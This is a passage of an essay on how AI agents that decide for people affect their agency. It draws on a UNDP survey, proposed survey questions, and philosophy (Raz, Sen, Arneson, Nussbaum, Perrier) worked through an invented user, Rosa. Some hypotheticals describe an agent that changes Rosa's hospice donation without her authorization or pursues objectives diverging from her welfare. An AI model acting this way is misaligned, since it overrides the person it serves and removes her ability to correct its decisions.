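The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) asked people directly about AI and control. It covered 21 countries with 63% of the world's population, in 36 languages. The polling company GeoPoll interviewed about 1,000 people per country between November 2024 and January 2025. About 20% of respondents already used AI. In countries with low, medium and high levels of human development, about two-thirds of respondents expected to use it in education, health and work.

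The survey compared people's current sense of agency with the agency they expected to have in a future shaped by AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that people of all ages in countries with very high human development expected to lose control over their lives within five years because of AI, though younger people expected this less. UNDP (2026) confirmed that people in lower-income groups expected to gain control instead.

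The pattern is plausible because someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer or a private tutor has more to gain from software that can do some of what a lawyer or tutor does. People in richer countries are also more sceptical of AI in general. Tech Brew reports that 37.5% of people in the United States and 42.5% in Germany had faith in AI's potential for good.

But these two countries were also the only ones GeoPoll surveyed online instead of by telephone, and people often give more positive answers to an interviewer than they do online. A fairer test would compare poorer countries with Australia, Greece and Japan, which are rich countries that GeoPoll surveyed by telephone.

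A more basic limit is that people were making predictions, most of them with little experience of AI, and all before AI agents were in wide use. A German who expects to lose control may be thinking about her job or about surveillance, and an Indian who expects to gain it may be thinking about exams. We can't tell from either answer whether anyone has lost control of a particular decision. If UNDP asked the same question again in 2030, we could see whether people's sense of control had changed, but it would be hard to attribute a change to AI because many other things will have changed too.

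### Questions that would detect ceded decisions

A better survey would ask about particular decisions, name the tasks and software involved, and check some of the answers. When Gallup tested questions about AI in several countries, people generally took the term to mean chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. An abstract definition of AI confused them more than it helped. If asked whether an AI makes decisions for her, Rosa might not think of the program that renews her insurance.

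These questions would cover most of what the existing surveys miss. Rosa's answers are again invented.

| Question | What it would detect | Rosa's answer about donations |
|---|---|---|
| Who made your most recent decision about this: you, you from an AI's suggestions, an AI with your approval, an AI without asking, or another person? | Loss of control | "I did, years ago" |
| What was the decision? (The interviewer checks the answer against a bank statement or other record.) | Whether she would notice a departure from what she wants | "The money went to the hospice" (wrong) |
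| When did you last change something the AI had decided, and did the change take effect? | Whether she can redirect it | "I never have" |
| When did you last do this yourself? (She then tries a short example.) | Loss of skill | "More than a year ago" (she does the example well) |
| What do you want to happen that wouldn't benefit you, and is it happening? | Loss of goals beyond her own welfare | "I want the hospice to stay open, and I'm helping" (wrong) |
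| Did you want only the result, or to take part in bringing it about? | Loss of instrumental agency success | "I wanted to give something myself" |
| Did you agree to hand over this kind of decision, and would you do so again now that you have seen the record? | Whether she authorized it | "No, and I want it back" |

The interviewer should first ask Rosa what she thinks happened, then show her the record, and then ask whether she would hand over the decision again. The record and the short example are the most expensive parts, but without them the survey would depend on what Rosa knows about things she has stopped paying attention to. For the tenants' ballots, the example could be a real notice with two proposals to compare.

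No questionnaire can fully establish whether someone has effective freedom, so researchers would also have to run the test described earlier on copies of Rosa's agent, with her permission. They would need separate questions about what tenants can still do as a group.

Researchers should interview the same people before and after they get an AI agent, and compare them with similar people who don't have one yet. Otherwise they might attribute existing differences to the agent, since people who hand over their finances may always have disliked making financial decisions. A study that randomly chose which volunteers to offer an agent immediately and which to offer one a year later would largely solve this problem. It would have to run for more than a few months to detect a slow loss of skill.

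The results would be more useful as separate figures than as one score. Ceding many decisions isn't a loss in itself, so researchers could flag a ceded decision for closer study only if the person didn't know the result, couldn't change it, or rejected it when she saw the record. This rule would flag Rosa's donations but not her medical appointments.

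## Is higher welfare with fewer decisions a net loss?

Suppose researchers run that study and find that people with AI agents become healthier, richer and more satisfied while deciding less for themselves. Rosa would still have to choose whether to keep her agent, and a government might have to choose which agents to allow. Both would need a way to weigh the gain in welfare against the loss of decision-making.

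Suppose Rosa can have any of four arrangements, and we can score each out of ten for welfare and for agency. The welfare score covers her health, money and contentment. The agency score covers how well she can form and pursue her own goals, including goals that don't benefit her.

| | Welfare | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5 | 7 |
| **AI advises** | 7 | 7 |
| **AI decides, and she can take decisions back** | 9 | 5 |
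| **AI decides, and she can't** | 9 | 2 |

Whether Rosa loses by moving from the second row to the third depends on why agency matters. It might matter only as a means to welfare, or as part of welfare. It might also be a separate value to weigh against welfare, or everyone might need a minimum of it that no amount of welfare can replace.

### Agency as a means to welfare

If agency is only a means, Rosa should look only at the welfare column. Deciding for yourself is still useful on this view, because people usually know their own lives better than anyone else, learn from practice, and can refuse to deal with someone who treats them badly. But the first reason gets weaker as AI systems learn more about their users.

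The philosopher Richard Arneson, a persistent critic of the capability approach, pointed out in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare* (1989) that being able to trek to the South Pole makes no difference to someone who will never want to. A capability theorist therefore has to say how much each capability counts. If we value Rosa's options by her own considered preferences, as Arneson then proposed, the approach becomes a theory about opportunities for welfare, but if we use any other standard, we judge her life by an ideal she may reject.

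Arneson later gave up the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his recent work for the idea that people have reason to value whatever is objectively valuable, even if they don't value it. Neither view makes a decision worth keeping just because it is Rosa's, unless self-direction is objectively valuable.

Arneson (2010), in *Two cheers for capabilities*, asks which standard we should use to judge who is worse off, given that justice sometimes requires helping the worse off even when doing so lowers total welfare. Suppose a city can help either Rosa, who has an AI whose decisions she can't take back, or a neighbour who has no AI. The neighbour has less welfare than Rosa (5 against 9) but more agency (7 against 2). The city can't decide whom to help until it picks a standard.

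*Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?* (2007) argues more generally for using welfare. If a theory requires us to distribute several kinds of means, we can generally make everyone better off by departing from it. Suppose the city gives Rosa and her sister equal help and an equal say in how it works. If Rosa would prefer more help and her sister more say, both gain when Rosa trades some of her say for some of her sister's help. Someone who cares about freedom can't easily object, because both sisters would agree to the trade.

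The last two rows of the table are the harder case for this view. Both score 9 for welfare, so Rosa apparently loses nothing if she can never take her decisions back. A defender can reply that the off switch is insurance against the AI failing. Suppose the chance of failure is 10%, and that if the AI fails, Rosa's welfare falls to 5 with the switch and to 1 without it. Her expected welfare is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6 with the switch and 8.2 without it, so the switch adds 0.4 points. If the chance of failure is 0.1%, the switch adds only 0.004 points.

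Many people would mind losing it far more than that. Deciding may have value of its own, or a lifetime of dealing with fallible people and machines may have given us an intuition that misleads us here. It is hard to tell which, since nobody has ever had an adviser that reliable.

### Evidence from people without jobs

Studies of work give some support to the idea that choice is good for people. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, examines people without ordinary jobs for evidence of how others might fare if AI did most of the work. Losing a job usually lowers people's life satisfaction and harms their mental health by more than the lost income can explain. Yet over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues think one major reason is that most retirees chose to stop working.

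Comparisons within each group suggest the same thing. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, for example by illness, a layoff or the need to care for a relative. They report worse physical and mental well-being than voluntary retirees, even when researchers control for health, income, type of job and life events. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were coping worst, even compared with mothers who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

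These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of choice. Poor health pushes people out of work and also makes them unhappy, and statistical controls may not fully remove this effect. Social expectations matter as well. When unemployed Germans reach retirement age and become pensioners, their life satisfaction rises, though their income and daily routine hardly change. They have no more control over their days than before, but people no longer expect them to work.

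Even if choice does cause the difference, the finding supports agency as a means, because it shows that choice raises well-being. It can't show that choice matters in itself, since every outcome in these studies is some measure of how well people are doing. If an AI made people's decisions and they did just as well on every measure, such studies would record no loss. (Some scales of "eudaimonic" well-being, which concerns purpose and self-realization, count autonomy as a component. On those scales a loss of autonomy lowers well-being by definition, so they assume that agency is part of welfare and can't test it.)

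Rosa's loss is also a different kind of loss. A voluntary retiree makes one large decision and then has plenty of time to make others. The studies compare people who chose their situation with people who didn't, and provide little evidence about how many decisions anyone needs to make. They are a good reason to let people choose whether to have an AI agent, and to worry about an employer or landlord who insists on one.

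The review's evidence on financial dependence is closer to Rosa's case. Women with their own income find it easier to leave unhappy marriages, but happily married women with their own income are no more likely to divorce. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. Someone can be content for decades and be harmed by her dependence only when the arrangement ends, so a welfare score taken before then wouldn't reflect the harm.

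### Agency as part of welfare

The philosopher Joseph Raz defends a closer connection between agency and welfare. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that in a society where people are expected to choose their own jobs, partners and homes, nobody can prosper without directing their own life. On his view, a woman in such a society whose AI arranged her good job and good marriage is missing part of what makes a life go well. But this argument depends on the society expecting people to choose. If AI agents came to make those choices for nearly everyone, people might be able to prosper without choosing, and Raz's argument would give them little reason to want their decisions back.

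Another version relies on endorsement, a person's acceptance of what she does and has. Olsaretti (2005) uses this idea to examine the role of freedom in Sen's approach, after Cohen charged that Sen overstated how much well-being depends on freedom and activity. If a job or a friendship does Rosa its full good only when she endorses it, an AI alone can't make her life go well. But she can endorse things she never decided, such as her new boilers, so this argument protects fewer decisions than Raz's does.

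If either version is right, we have to change the scores in the table. A welfare score of 9 for an AI whose decisions Rosa can't take back would already have to reflect her lack of agency, so subtracting more for it would count the same loss twice.

### Autonomy and the first welfare theorem

Economists who treat autonomy as part of welfare also have to reconsider the first welfare theorem. According to this theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The theorem assumes that there is a market for everything that matters, that everyone takes prices as given, and that people affect each other only through prices.

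Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that it also assumes a simple picture of agency, in which people choose for themselves, their preferences are fixed in advance, and everything else is a tool. Rosa's agent doesn't fit this picture because it makes choices whose results Rosa lives with.

Perrier writes a person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is what she consumes, r is her rights concerning her own autonomy, and s is the institutions around her, such as the rules on delegation and manipulation. Autonomy enters in two ways. People value it, and it is also a condition for treating their choices as evidence of what is good for them. The revised theorem has seven assumptions, which in plain terms are:

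- A rule settles, before trading starts, which AI systems count as having welfare of their own. Humans always count.
- Every right that affects anyone's welfare has a price, an assigned owner or legal protection.
- An AI that acts for someone either pursues exactly that person's welfare or faces charges that lead it to choose what is best for her.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or answering to a regulator.
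- Prices or institutions account for the origin, quality and alignment of whatever people buy, and for who is liable if it fails.
- Everyone takes prices as given and picks the best bundle they can afford.
- Welfare varies smoothly, and some small change in what a person buys could always make her better off.

Under these assumptions, every equilibrium is what Perrier calls autonomy-Pareto efficient. This means that no feasible arrangement with the same institutions and the same assigned and protected rights would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

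The proof follows the classical one. If a better arrangement existed, anyone who gained would get a bundle that costs more than the one they chose, since otherwise they would have chosen it. Nobody else's bundle could cost less than before. The new arrangement would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because no feasible output is worth more at equilibrium prices than what the economy already produces. If every AI system is a tool and rights never vary, we get the original theorem.

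Perrier expects AI to threaten the assumptions about delegation and manipulation in particular. If either fails, the market might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For delegation, Perrier also shows that if the agent's objective never differs from the user's welfare by more than some amount, the user loses at most twice that amount. Suppose Rosa's agent misjudges every insurance plan by at most one point out of ten. It might value two plans at 8 when one is worth 9 to her and the other 7, and buy the worse one. She would then lose two points, the maximum possible.

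The theorem is most useful as a checklist of what can go wrong, because its conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. W is a single number that already includes a trade-off between autonomy and everything else, and Perrier doesn't say how to set that trade-off. The theorem also doesn't determine which rights people should be able to sell. If Rosa's right to take back her decisions has a price, she may sell it and end up with an agency score of 2. That result can be efficient, but so can one where the law protects the right, because the theorem only compares arrangements with the same protections.

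The model also assumes that people always maximize their own welfare, so it leaves out commitments like the rent strike. An efficient economy can also be very unequal. Perrier leaves the question of when such an equilibrium exists to later work.

### Weighing agency against welfare

Sen treats agency as a separate value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* supports including more than one value because happiness clearly matters, but it isn't obvious that nothing else does. But if agency is a separate value, we need to know how much welfare it is worth, and people disagree about that.

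Sen replies in *Inequality Reexamined* and elsewhere that we can often do without exact weights. We first rank one option above another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. We then ask which weights people can defend after discussion, and rank one option above another only if it comes out ahead on all of them. If the defensible weights produce different rankings of two options, we leave those options unranked, so the overall ranking is partial.

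Each of Rosa's four arrangements scores (1 − a) × welfare + a × agency, where a is the share of the weight given to agency.

| | Formula | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5 + 2a | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| **AI advises** | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| **AI decides, revocably** | 9 − 4a | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| **AI decides, irrevocably** | 9 − 7a | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Getting advice from an AI is better for Rosa than having no AI under any positive weights, because it gives her more welfare and the same agency. An AI whose decisions she can take back is better than one whose decisions she can't, because it gives her more agency and the same welfare. Whether advice is better than the revocable AI depends on a, the weight given to agency. Advice scores 7 and the revocable AI scores 9 − 4a, so they tie at a = 0.5, and advice is better only if agency has more than half the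 weight.

Suppose people agree only that agency deserves between 30% and 60% of the weight. Throughout that range, advice and the revocable AI are each better than both no AI and an irrevocable AI. We still can't rank advice against the revocable AI, or the irrevocable AI against no AI. But people with quite different values could agree to reject the last two without settling on an exact weight.

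Sen thinks that some of these gaps close when people learn more or think harder, that others may never close, and that it is reasonable to pick any option that no other option is better than. That leaves Rosa with a choice between advice and a revocable AI. She should make it herself, because an AI that decided how much weight her agency gets would in effect be deciding how much of her life to run.

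### The limits of the scores

Giving agency half the weight means nothing until we set the scales. If researchers spaced the agency scores differently, so that the revocable AI scored 3 instead of 5 for the same loss, the break-even weight would fall from a half to a third.

Adding the scores also assumes that a point of agency is worth the same however much welfare someone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some capabilities are complementary, since a person with no food gets very little from their other capabilities. We could reflect this crudely by multiplying the two scores, which gives the four arrangements 35, 49, 45 and 18. Advice then scores higher than the revocable AI, although the two tie when we add the scores with equal weights.

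The method for setting the weights can also settle the issue in advance. One proposal is to weight each capability by how much it contributes to people's satisfaction with life. Agency would then count only as far as it made people more satisfied, which is close to treating it as a means to satisfaction.

The agency score also doesn't show what a person has lost. A score of 5 could mean that the AI handles all of Rosa's small purchases or that it chose her career. It could also mean that she has little control but a lot of effective freedom, as the residents had after the malaria programme rid their district of the disease. If her agent cancels the hospice donation, her score might fall by only a fraction of a point, and the drop wouldn't show that she had lost a commitment.

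### A minimum that welfare can't replace

Nussbaum's thresholds are the best-known example of a minimum that must be met regardless of any surplus elsewhere. A minimum agency score of 4 would exclude the irrevocable AI, even if its welfare score rose from 9 to 10. The minimum doesn't rank the other three arrangements. If we then picked the one with the most welfare, Rosa would get the revocable AI. With a minimum of 6, she would get advice.

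The main argument for a floor is that people need agency to reconsider their other exchanges. If Rosa trades some savings for a better flat and regrets it, she can try to reverse the trade, which she couldn't do if she had traded away her ability to decide. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the reason to respect his choice is his liberty, which the sale would end.

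But irrevocable arrangements sometimes serve a person's agency. A woman with early dementia might want to lock in instructions for her money while she still understands them, so that a fraudster can't later talk her out of them. A floor that forbade this would override one of the most important choices she has left. It seems better to apply the floor to what a person can do with her life as a whole, and to make exceptions for someone who will soon lose her agency anyway.

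Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, objects to theories of justice that give absolute priority to ensuring that people have enough. Applied to agency, with the minimum set at 4, such a theory would put raising one person from 3.9 to 4 ahead of any benefit to any number of people already above 4. It would also ignore whether the person had knowingly brought the shortfall on herself. Knight suggests that defenders of a minimum could balance it against other considerations. That is more plausible, but a large enough gain in welfare could then justify going below the minimum. The case for a strict minimum is strongest for permanent losses, because a person who has put too little weight on her agency can correct the mistake only while she has enough of it left.

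### Which decisions count?

Few people would miss choosing between washing liquids, but most would mind if someone else chose their career. Counting decisions would give the wrong answer, since people buy household goods every week and choose a career only a few times.

Raz's account of autonomy helps explain the difference. He thinks an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to use them, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates adequacy with two characters. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but no way out. He can choose whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear, but none of his choices matters much. A woman lives on a small desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Every choice she makes could save or end her life, so she can never think about anything else.

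In Raz's view, neither of them is autonomous. People need some options with large, lasting consequences and others with small ones, and the options have to differ in more than trivial ways.

An AI agent could put Rosa in something like the pit by choosing her job, her home and her friends while leaving her hundreds of choices about meals and films. But an agent could also free someone in a position like the hunted woman's. The single parent mentioned earlier, for example, would make fewer decisions but become more autonomous if an agent arranged her shifts and benefits.

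Work is probably one of the large decisions for most people. Chan and colleagues report that in studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working after they won. In Sweden, many of them used the money to take unpaid leave or shorten their hours, which gave them more say over when they worked.

How much a decision matters also depends on the person and the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the choice of washing liquid would become important if one brand affected people's health. It would also matter to the volunteer who clears rubbish from the river if one brand polluted the water. An AI agent that compared only prices and cleaning power would treat the choice as trivial and might buy the harmful brand every month.

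Rosa may well spend more on electricity than the forty dollars a month she gives to the hospice that nursed her mother. She would still lose more if her agent chose where to donate than if it chose her electricity tariff, because any cheap, reliable tariff will do, while no other charity could replace that hospice for her.
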